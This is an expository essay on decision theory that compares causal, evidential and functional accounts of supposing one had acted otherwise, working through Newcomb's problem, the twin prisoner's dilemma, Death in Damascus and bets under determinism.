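# Supposing one had acted otherwise: causal, evidential, algorithmic, self-locating and policy-based accounts in decision theory

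## What does it mean to suppose that one had acted otherwise?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what its acts will bring about. In most versions, the agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. To compare acts this way, the agent has to imagine performing each of them, although it will perform only one. Philosophers call this supposition, which means taking a claim as given for the sake of argument and asking what else would then be true. They have disagreed about how to suppose one's own acts since Robert Nozick published a puzzle on the subject in 1969. The disagreement matters in practice because two ways of supposing the same act can lead to opposite choices.

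The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student whose bad reasoning shows why an agent needs supposition. The student reasons that they will either pass the exam or not, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that they had therefore better not study. If passing is worth 100, the effort of studying subtracts 10, and the student uses a 60% chance of passing for both acts, then studying scores 50 and not studying scores 60. Not studying scores 10 more whatever the probability, as long as the student uses the same one for both acts. But the chance of passing depends on the act. If it is 90% on the supposition that the student studies and 40% on the supposition that the student doesn't, studying scores 80 and not studying scores 40.

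The formula for the expected utility of an act *a* therefore needs a probability for each outcome *o* that takes the act into account:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* on the supposition of *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*. The formula does not specify how the agent should interpret "on the supposition of *a*". This hardly matters for the student, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of passing, so the obvious interpretations agree.

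Elsewhere they differ. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the blank as a hooked arrow between act and outcome, and present the main theories as competing interpretations of that arrow. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent uses ordinary conditional probability, asking how likely the outcome is given that it performed *a*. In causal decision theory (CDT), it asks what *a* would cause. In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, it asks what would follow if the mathematical function that its decision process computes had *a* as its output.

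Yudkowsky and Soares take this view of the dispute from the philosopher James Joyce, who wrote in 1999 that decision theories disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and not about what is valuable. Joyce supported this with a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain coherence conditions ranks acts as if by expected utility. The theorem yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probability in the expected utility formula. Kment takes the same approach in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. He introduces a probability function "under the supposition" of an act, defines it only by its place in the formula, and treats decision theorists as arguing about which function belongs there.

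### Indicative and subjunctive supposition

Everyday language already has two ways of supposing. The usual illustration concerns Lee Harvey Oswald, who shot President Kennedy in Dallas in 1963:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but doubt "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Kennedy certainly died of gunshot wounds, so if Oswald wasn't the killer, someone else was. It doesn't follow that a second gunman stood ready in case Oswald failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a world in which a lone fanatic other than Oswald killed Kennedy for his own reasons. In that world the first sentence is true and the second is false, even though the facts about the shooting are the same for both,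 so the two sentences cannot mean the same thing.

In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) distinguish indicative from subjunctive supposition by how one's opinions change. Supposing something indicatively means changing one's opinions as one would on learning that it is true, while supposing it subjunctively means changing them as one would on learning that a "local miracle" had suddenly made it true. They judge that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed on the subjunctive supposition that Oswald hadn't shot him, because a world where Oswald fired and missed is more like the actual one than a world with a second shooter. They also warn that grammar is only a rough guide to which kind of supposition is meant.

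The same split appears when a person thinks about her own choices. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we suppose indicatively that she picked up the $1, we conclude that she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. If we suppose subjunctively that she had picked up the $1, we conclude that she would have been $99 worse off. For Eva and colleagues, the debate between evidential and causal decision theorists is about which of these suppositions an agent should use to evaluate its options. That seems right but incomplete, because someone who chooses subjunctive supposition still has to say what the miracle alters, and FDT and several other proposals answer that question differently from CDT.

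### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Nozick's puzzle is named after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time has already forecast what the agent will do. Before leaving, she put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to one-box, and left it empty otherwise.

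| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, but nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes only one gets $1,000,000.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis, a committed two-boxer, traces the quarrel between one-boxers and two-boxers to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers are convinced by the indicative conditional that if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers are convinced by the counterfactual that if I took only one box I would be a thousand dollars poorer than I will be after taking both. An agent can accept both conditionals, so the payoff table alone cannot settle the argument. The two conceptions of rationality conflict even when the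 predictor is much less than 99% reliable. In the earlier *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis calculated that, if utility is proportional to money, the agent need only think the predictor is right a little more than 50.05% of the time, averaged over the two choices.

That earlier paper connects Newcomb's problem to a more familiar one. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations.

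| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Again, the agent gains $1,000 by defecting whatever the twin does, but two agents who both defect for this reason end up with $1,000 each when they could have had $1 million each.

Lewis held that the Prisoners' Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. Defecting corresponds to taking the guaranteed thousand, and each prisoner gets a million if and only if the other does not take the thousand. The other prisoner's choice therefore plays the role of the prediction. It need not come earlier, as long as the agent cannot affect it. Lewis remarked that the best way to predict someone is to simulate him, by putting a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watching what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom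 copy, a pattern of bits in a computer, an arrangement of beads on an abacus, or just another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

### Weighing an act that will not happen

An agent's alternatives look less like real possibilities when the agent is a machine. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how a designer should define the best decision for a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure is going to select exactly one action, so the designer must explain what other actions it "could have taken". Even with a list of those actions, the designer must still explain how to construct the situation in which a deterministic part of the world does something that it doesn't do.

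The essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* illustrates this with a robot that learns its source code is "A". The robot believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time and finds that A returns X. The robot would like to keep believing that it could have taken Y. But in a world where it took Y with the same code and the same observations, A would return Y. That world is inconsistent, because A is a fixed computation that returns X on those observations.

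Supposing one had acted otherwise is difficult for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game. To the player, the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images. The function accepts any sequence of presses, so the player can ask about ones he will never make. An agent inside its own world has no such function, and its choice is itself a fact about that world. In the paper's example, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it already knows that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and calculating what to expect given that it takes the $5 requires dividing zero by zero.

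Letting an agent toss a coin does not settle what it means to suppose that the agent had acted otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that a good decision process in such a case deterministically selects a mixture of acts, say a 50% chance of each. We then have to ask what it means to suppose that the process had selected different odds.

A better response appeals to ignorance. Lewis insisted that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what he will do, and if so, none of his options has probability zero. This explains how an agent can consider an act it won't perform, but not what else is true in the scenario it considers. A two-boxing robot may be unsure whether it will one-box, and still need to know whether to imagine the opaque box as full when it imagines taking only that box.

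The question is related to the problem of free will. Choosing seems to require that one could have done otherwise, and philosophers dispute whether anyone could have if the past and the laws of nature settle everything. Decision theorists need something narrower, a way to assign a number to an outcome on the supposition that one had acted otherwise. People need this to evaluate their options whether or not they believe they are free.

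### Act, algorithm, program and policy

"The agent does something else" can mean several things, and four terms help distinguish them. An act is what the agent does on one occasion, such as taking a single box. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* defines an algorithm as a procedure that takes a description of a problem and a set of observations and outputs an action. A program is a procedure written in a particular code. A policy assigns an act, or a probability for each act, to every observation the agent might make, including observations it never will make. It does not specify the procedure that produces these assignments.

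One robot might calculate expected utilities while another looks up its answers in a prewritten list. If their answers match for every possible observation, they have the same policy but different programs and algorithms. A single deterministic program, however, cannot produce two policies. The distinction between act and algorithm matters most for what follows. If determinism is true, physics determines which act the robot performs, but what its algorithm returns for a given input is a mathematical fact.

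A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, which a full description of the world may leave open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with the standard example, in which the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realizes that he is that shopper.

### What the supposition might change

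Imagine a deterministic robot in Newcomb's problem that will take both boxes but supposes that it takes only one. It might suppose that any of the following is different.

- The bodily act. The robot's arm reaches for one box, and only the effects of that movement differ. Causal decision theorists usually have this in mind, and one can model it as an intervention from outside that sets the act and ignores its causes.
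- The past. As Kment explains, in a deterministic world any stretch of earlier history, together with the laws, leaves room for only one act. If the laws stay as they are, a robot that takes one box must have a different history behind it. The bodily act therefore cannot differ all by itself.
- The laws. The robot can keep its actual history almost to the moment of choice and suppose a small violation of the actual laws just before its arm moves.
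- The output of the algorithm. The essay *Decision theory*, which sorts agents by the thing they treat as open to choice, describes one that puts an abstract computation into its diagram of causes, upstream of both its own act and the predictor's belief. A different output then changes both, although mathematics rules that output out.
- The program. The same essay describes an agent that treats its own "innards" as the thing to choose. A related proposal in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* is that a robot that took the other action would not have found that its code was A. It would have been running something else, perhaps "B", and a predictor who studied its code would have studied B.
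- Which instance the robot is. If the predictor works by simulation, the robot may be unable to tell whether it is the one standing before the real boxes or the one inside the predictor's simulation.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, build on an agent's uncertainty about which instance it is and distinguish this from choosing the algorithm's output. An agent that treats the output as its choice believes it determines both the prediction and the physical act. An agent that is unsure which instance it is believes it determines only one of them, but does not know which. This second agent still supposes a different act and reasons causally about its effects, but it does not have to imagine a fixed computation having a different output.

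## What does causal decision theory hold fixed when it supposes a different act?

A causal decision theorist who supposes a different act changes the act and whatever it influences, and holds everything else fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box keeps its contents because the predictor settled them before the agent chose. Stating this rule precisely takes some work, and everyday English helps only a little.

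In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone who took both boxes, faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can hear a true reading of "If you had taken one box, she would have predicted that, and you would have got $1,000,000." They can also hear one of "If you had taken one box, she would still have predicted two, and you would have got nothing." To hear the first as true, they reason backwards from the act to what must have led to it. Causal decision theory needs the second reading, so telling an agent to suppose its acts subjunctively does not yet tell it to suppose them causally.

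The word "causal" can also mislead, because CDT is concerned with causal influence, meaning whether the outcome varies with the act, rather than with whether the act causes the outcome. In a case that Gallow takes from Brian Hedden, you want a window broken, and someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the breakage, but the window breaks whether you throw or not, so according to every version of CDT, you should not throw. The usual slogan, that one should choose the act with the best effects, works only because an act's effects nearly always vary with it.

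### Four ways to make the supposition exact

In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of a counterfactual conditional. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which first appeared in 1978, developed the suggestion into a theory:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* □→ *o*) × U(*o*)

The boxed arrow means "if the agent were to do *a*, then *o* would result". On Stalnaker's account, this is true if *o* results in the nearest possible world where the agent does *a*, meaning the one most like the actual world. Gibbard and Harper contrasted this quantity with one that uses ordinary conditional probabilities and measures how welcome the news of the act would be.

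The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would produce. Gallow's counterexample is a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays back $1 on heads, so anyone who takes it loses $99 or $100. Suppose it is indeterminate how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" are both false in every possible world, so both have probability zero. The sum is therefore zero, which gives a certain loss the same value as declining the bet. On some accounts of indeterminacy, "you would lose either $99 or $100" can still be true when neither half is, but this doesn't help because the formula uses the probabilities of the halves.

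Lewis's own version, from 1981, avoids this by dividing up the possibilities differently:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*a* & *K*)

Each *K* is a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Lewis built these hypotheses from counterfactuals about chances. For example, one might be that heads would have a chance of one half if you took the bet. This gives the bet its correct value of −$99.50. Brian Skyrms used the same formula, but his *K*s describe the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, because he thought subjunctive conditionals were too ambiguous to base the theory on. For Newcomb's problem, both need only two hypotheses, that the box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever the agent does.

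Using a different list of possibilities can reverse the verdict. Suppose the agent considers only whether the predictor is right or wrong, and stays 99% confident that she is right whichever act it considers. One-boxing then scores 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing scores 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis knew that this kind of formula gives different answers for different lists, so he allowed only dependency hypotheses. Whether the predictor is right is not a dependency hypothesis, because it varies with the act. If she predicted two boxes, the agent would make her wrong by taking one. The $990,000 comes from holding the prediction's accuracy fixed while its content varies with the act, but a causal theorist holds the content fixed.

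Lewis's version still assumes that there is a fact about what the chances would be. James Joyce, whose theorem covers both EDT and CDT, doubted this. Suppose you had one more child than you ever will. What is the chance that she would become a dentist? Joyce's answer was that the facts don't settle any number. He and Howard Sobel preferred a method that Lewis had introduced in 1976, called imaging. Every world where the agent doesn't do *a* gives its probability to the nearest world where it does, or shares it among several such worlds. If *W*ₐ(*o*) is the share of world *W*'s probability that ends up in worlds with outcome *o*, then:

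Pₐ(*o*) = Σ P(*W*) × *W*ₐ(*o*)

EU(*a*) = Σ Pₐ(*o*) × U(*o*)

The sum for Pₐ runs over all possible worlds, whereas conditioning, the method of EDT, discards the worlds where the agent doesn't do *a* and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that I own one should make me more confident that I am rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes me poorer. Conditioning on owning a Rolex therefore raises the probability that I am rich, while imaging on it lowers that probability.

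Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference numerically. Suppose an agent considers itself equally likely to take one box or two, and believes the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| World | Before supposing | Conditioned on one-boxing | Imaged on one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

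Imaging on one-boxing moves the 0.495 probability of the world where the agent takes two boxes and the opaque one is empty to the world where it takes only the opaque box and finds it empty. That world counts as nearest because the act has no influence over the contents. The opaque box is therefore 50% likely to be full both before and after the supposition. Fusco's key feature of imaging is that if the agent is certain its acts have no influence on some state of the world, imaging on them leaves that state's probability unchanged. Imaging also avoids the division by zero that occurs in conditioning when the agent is certain it won't perform an act.

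A fourth version uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write it this way:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(Act = *a*)) × U(*o*)

The agent draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects. To suppose *a*, it sets the variable Act to *a*, updates only the variables downstream of Act, and holds the rest fixed. It ignores the arrows that lead into Act, so it doesn't have to ask what would have made it act differently if determinism is true. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's disposition to both its act and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the box. No arrow runs from the act to the box, so changing the act doesn't change the contents. This method doesn't require ranking worlds by nearness, but the agent must already know which way the arrows run.

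Gallow proves that the versions based on counterfactuals, dependency hypotheses and imaging agree on the value of every act if it is determinate what each act would lead to and some technical conditions hold. One condition is that the agent has no special evidence about how chance events will turn out, such as a trustworthy report from the future. Lewis's formula needs this condition because it still conditions on the act within each hypothesis. Lewis thought the versions differed mainly in emphasis. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this attitude "too ecumenical", and Armendt also regards the differences as philosophically significant. The differences are real, but they arise in cases with odd chances or odd evidence, and all four versions agree about Newcomb's problem.

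### The dominance argument for two-boxing

Suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability *q*, and is sure that it is standing in front of the real boxes and is not part of the predictor's simulation. Then:

EU(one box) = 1,000,000*q*

EU(two boxes) = 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. An act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and the argument for two-boxing is that one should never choose a dominated act. The student who decided not to study for the exam made the same argument, which failed because studying influences whether one passes. Causal theorists therefore rely on dominance only when the act does not influence which state is actual. Evidential theorists would also require that the act not be evidence about the state.

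The value of *q* can change while the agent deliberates. If the agent becomes certain that it will one-box, it should think the box 99% likely to be full, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000. If it becomes certain that it will two-box, *q* drops to 1%, and the values drop to $10,000 and $11,000. As Fusco points out, both values fall as the agent leans towards two-boxing, but the gap stays the same, so CDT's advice never depends on what the agent expects to do. Sobel argued that this advice is the same even if the predictor is perfect. An agent who one-boxes is then certain to get $1,000,000, but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both.

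One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up poorer if two-boxing is rational. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because the predictor gives the two groups different options. Nearly all two-boxers had to choose between nothing and $1,000, and took the $1,000. Nearly all one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 and settled for $1,000,000. On this view, one-boxers are richer because they had better options, even though they chose badly among them. Many causal theorists also concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because it will influence the prediction. They maintain that one-boxing itself is still irrational when the time comes to choose.

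Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet and would do very well if a predictor paid only the people who followed it. They deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she pays according to what she expects an agent to do, however it reaches its decision, and anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. They also object that calling one-boxers irrational assumes the point in dispute. This objection is fair if the reply is meant to show that two-boxing is right, but most causal theorists rest that claim on the dominance argument and use the reply only to explain why the rational choosers have less money.

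### Exact copies

The twin prisoner's dilemma is harder for the causal theorist. The arithmetic is the same, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Suppose the agent is a deterministic computer program, and two exact copies of it run far apart on identical inputs. Unless a machine malfunctions, both copies will make the same choice.

If the agent is 99% sure that its copy will defect, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. The agent has no reason to expect either amount, because its copy will make the same choice it does. The agent will receive $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. CDT gets its figures by giving weight to cases where one copy cooperates and the other defects, which never happens when two sound copies of a deterministic program receive the same input.

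The causal theorist can answer that cooperating is only evidence that the copy will cooperate. The agent cannot affect the copy's choice, and whatever the copy does, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. An agent that cooperates is lucky to have a partner that also cooperates, but it forgoes the extra $1,000. The advice about dispositions also carries over. Before the copying, CDT would favour turning the program into a cooperator, since both copies would inherit the change, but after the copying it recommends defection.

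This answer is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because nobody in the twins' case is rewarding a type of character. Also, to say that a cooperator "would have" gained $1,000 by defecting, the causal theorist has to imagine the same program giving two different answers to the same input. With a predictor who is wrong 1% of the time, the corresponding mismatch does sometimes happen. The causal theorist's best defence is probably that the supposition is meant to isolate the difference the act makes from everything that merely goes along with it, not to forecast what the agent will receive. This defence will not satisfy someone who thinks a decision theory should value acts by what one can expect to get from them.

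### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's advice stays the same however confident the agent becomes about its own choice. In other problems the advice can change with that confidence, as in a story that Gibbard and Harper (1978) brought into decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo.

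Suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance, and that a person dies only if the book names the city where he will be. Suppose also that the book is an excellent predictor. In Fusco's version, surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the man starts out 60% confident that the book names Damascus, going to Damascus is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6, so he sets off for Aleppo. But as he becomes more confident that he will go there, he becomes more confident that the book names Aleppo, and Aleppo starts to look worse than Damascus. The value of going to either city is roughly 10 times the probability that he goes to the other one.

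The man can't influence what is written in the book, so he holds it fixed when he compares the two cities, as the agent in Newcomb's problem holds fixed the contents of the box. But he doesn't know what is written in the book, and his own leanings are evidence about it. Whichever city he settles on, he will believe he would have survived in the other.

Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it is still causally best once the agent expects to make it. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because CDT values two-boxing $1,000 more than one-boxing whichever the agent is certain it will do. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable.

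Most causalist treatments of the case build on Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent gradually raises the probability of acts that look better than its current mix of inclinations and lowers the probability of those that look worse. Soares and Levinstein work through Joyce's version of this approach. In their example, survival is worth $1,000, and the man is in Damascus and must pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. Joyce holds that he should not act on these figures yet. The man considers himself rational, so if fleeing looks better, that is evidence that he will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. He has to revise his probabilities and calculate again. He can stop when he is 50.05% confident that he will stay, because both options then have the same value and calculating again would not change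 his probabilities.

Causal theorists disagree about what he should do at that point. Joyce permits either act. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells the man only what to believe about his choice, not which choice is rational. *Dicing with death* describes the end of deliberation as a state of indecision, in which something other than deliberation has to break the tie. To the man, this will look like a chance process. Leaving the choice to such a process can be ratifiable even though deciding on either city is not, since a man who expects to leave it to chance at these odds sees no better option.

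Other problems have too many ratifiable choices. In Fusco's example, someone in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the prediction was that she would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if it was that she would go. Both choices are ratifiable, because each is causally best for someone certain of making it. If she starts 75% sure of staying, she values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75, and Skyrms's process leads her to stay for the $10. Fusco proposes a more permissive version of CDT that would also let her ride to Secaucus, on the grounds that by the time she gets close, she will be confident that the trip was the better choice. This seems hard to object to, but it makes what CDT allows depend on which changes of mind the agent may make before acting.

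Critics of CDT have built harder cases from Death's appointment book. Soares and Levinstein discuss one from Arif Ahmed in which fleeing is free and the man can buy a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether he buys it, but not how it will land. If he lets the coin choose his city, he has a 50% chance of surviving, and if he decides without it, he is certain to die. Under CDT, he still should not buy it. Death is in one city or the other, so CDT's calculation always makes at least one city worth $500 or more to him, while the coin is worth $499 after its price is subtracted. Even if he ends up undecided, he values each city at $500 while knowing that he will die in whichever one he picks.

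Soares and Levinstein's own case adds a third option, a climb up Mount Olympus.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Someone who dies on Olympus gets to talk with the gods, which makes dying there worth $500 after the cost of the climb. Going to Aleppo and staying in Damascus both dominate climbing, so every standard version of CDT rules the climb out. Death always predicts correctly, so those who follow CDT get nothing and those who climb get $500. Soares and Levinstein consider the case fatal to CDT, but it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem: one act does worse in every state, yet those who choose it reliably end up in a better state. A causal theorist who has already accepted that two-boxers will be poorer can accept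 this too. The random coin is a more awkward case for CDT, because neither going to Aleppo nor staying in Damascus dominates buying it. If Death is in Damascus, for example, the coin is worth $499 and staying is worth nothing.

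## Can a different act be supposed if the past and the laws of nature settle it?

Determinism is a problem for causal decision theory even without a predictor like Death. Causal theorists hold fixed whatever the agent cannot influence, and nobody can influence the distant past or the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together settle what the agent does, so an agent that holds both fixed cannot consistently suppose that it does anything else. Wolfgang Schwarz raises this problem in the blog post *Decision-making under determinism*, arguing that our reason for holding fixed what a twin did yesterday is equally a reason for holding fixed the laws.

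Laws are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one moment also match at every other moment. Suppose a woman raises her hand at noon. A world in which she keeps it down must then do one of three things:

- differ from the actual world at every earlier moment,
- break the actual laws, or
- contain a contradiction, because it has the same past and the same laws but a different act.

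Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, credit this trilemma to the philosopher Daniel Nolan. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, presents it as a clash between four plausible claims:

1. If you had chosen differently, no law of nature would have been violated.
2. If you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
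3. If you had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If certain things would have been so, then whatever follows from them would have been so too.

The initial conditions and the unbroken laws together entail every truth, including the truth about what you chose. By claims 1, 2 and 4, every truth would still have been true if you had chosen differently, which contradicts claim 3. A decision theorist can hardly give up claim 3, because then nothing would depend on the choice and every option would have the same utility.

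### Small miracles and backtracking

Lewis gave up claim 1. In a version of one of his examples, Nixon does not press a button that would start his washing machine. The nearest world where he presses it matches the actual world until shortly before the press. Then a neuron fires that did not actually fire, Nixon presses the button, and everything follows the actual laws from then on, so his clothes are clean an hour later. Lewis called the neuron's firing a small miracle because it violates the laws of the actual world, though not the laws of the world where it happens. This account suits causal decision theory because it keeps nearly all of the past fixed, including what a predictor has put in a box.

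Jeremy Goodman and several other philosophers give up claim 2 instead. On their view, called backtracking, the laws would have been the same but the past would have been different, all the way back to the beginning. Williamson and Sandgren report that defenders of this view say the differences would be tiny, such as a slightly different arrangement of atoms. Differences that small need not change what the predictor did, so these backtrackers can still hold the contents of the boxes fixed.

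The same choice arises for causal graphs. Vandenburgh's *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals* discusses a court that may order an execution, a captain who signals if it does, and two riflemen who shoot if they see the signal. The court gives no order, and the question is what would have happened if one rifleman had shot. Pearl's method overrides the rule connecting that rifleman to the signal, so he shoots alone. Vandenburgh prefers to keep the rules and change the model's inputs, so the court must have ordered the execution and both riflemen shoot.

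It sounds odd to say that the laws of physics would have been different if you had stopped reading a moment ago, and just as odd to say that the early universe would have been. The choice between these answers also matters to decision theorists, because an agent can bet on the laws or on the past.

### Ahmed's bets

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed describes Suzie, who is certain of determinism and must either raise or lower her hand. Each act places a different bet on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

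| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Lower hand | win $1 | lose $10 |

If Suzie raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this in advance, so it seems obvious that she should lower her hand.

Now suppose she evaluates her options using small miracles. The miracle happens just before her hand moves, so the world of 10 million BC is the same whichever act she supposes. P concerns only how things were then and what the actual laws make of it, so P has the same probability *p* on both suppositions:

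EU(raise) = 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1

EU(lower) = *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10

Raising her hand is worth $9 more than lowering it whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win. The mistake comes from giving weight to the $10 prize, which she could collect only if the actual laws failed. If she backtracks, P varies with her act. Raising is then worth −$1 and lowering is worth $1, so she correctly chooses to lower her hand.

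A causal theorist may reply that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where two-boxers accept that they will end up poorer. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people favour two-boxing, but everyone who heard about Suzie's bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred lowering the hand, including causal theorists, who denied that their theory recommends anything else. Suzie also needs to believe only in determinism, as many sensible people do, and not in a supernatural predictor.

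Giving up determinism would not remove the problem either. Suppose that, under the laws, some claim about the past is 20% likely to be true if Suzie raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it. If the claim is true, raising her hand pays $3 and lowering it pays $1. If it is false, raising her hand loses $1 and lowering it loses $3. On average she loses 20 cents by raising her hand and gains 20 cents by lowering it, but CDT values raising it at $2 more than lowering it.

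Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition about this case and thinks the informal version of it misleads people. If P means that the past causes Suzie to lower her hand, then P implies that she lowers it, and P may not be outside her control. This is a fair complaint about the informal version, but Ahmed's exact wording avoids it, because P could be true in a world where a miracle intervenes and she raises her hand anyway.

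Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition about a bet on the laws. In Williamson and Sandgren's version, a scientist is almost certain that a deterministic theory L is true, must endorse or deny it in a paper, and cares only about being right. Suppose L is true and the scientist endorses it. The nearest world where the scientist denies L contains a small miracle, so L is false there and the denial is correct. Denying L would therefore be right whenever endorsing it would be, so CDT permits the scientist to deny a theory they are almost certain is true.

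Gallow's version of the bet has a worse result. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens.

| | No miracle ever happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

If you take bet A, you get $10, but on the small-miracles account, a miracle would have occurred if you had taken bet B, and you would have got $11. If you take bet B, you get $1, and on the same account bet A would have paid nothing. Bet B looks better by $1 in both cases, so CDT recommends bet B, which gets you $1, over bet A, which gets you $10.

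Backtracking gives the right answer here, but Gallow uses the same payoffs against it. Let them depend on whether the universe began in a particular state that you are certain it began in. Bet A pays $10 if it did and nothing if it didn't, and bet B pays $1 or $11. A backtracker who takes bet A thinks that the universe would have begun differently if she had taken bet B, which would have paid $11. She therefore prefers bet B and gets $1. The two methods fail in different places:

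| | Using small miracles | Using backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Suzie's bets | loses $1 | wins $1 |
| Bet on whether a miracle happens | wins $1 | wins $10 |
| Bet on how the universe began | wins $10 | wins $1 |

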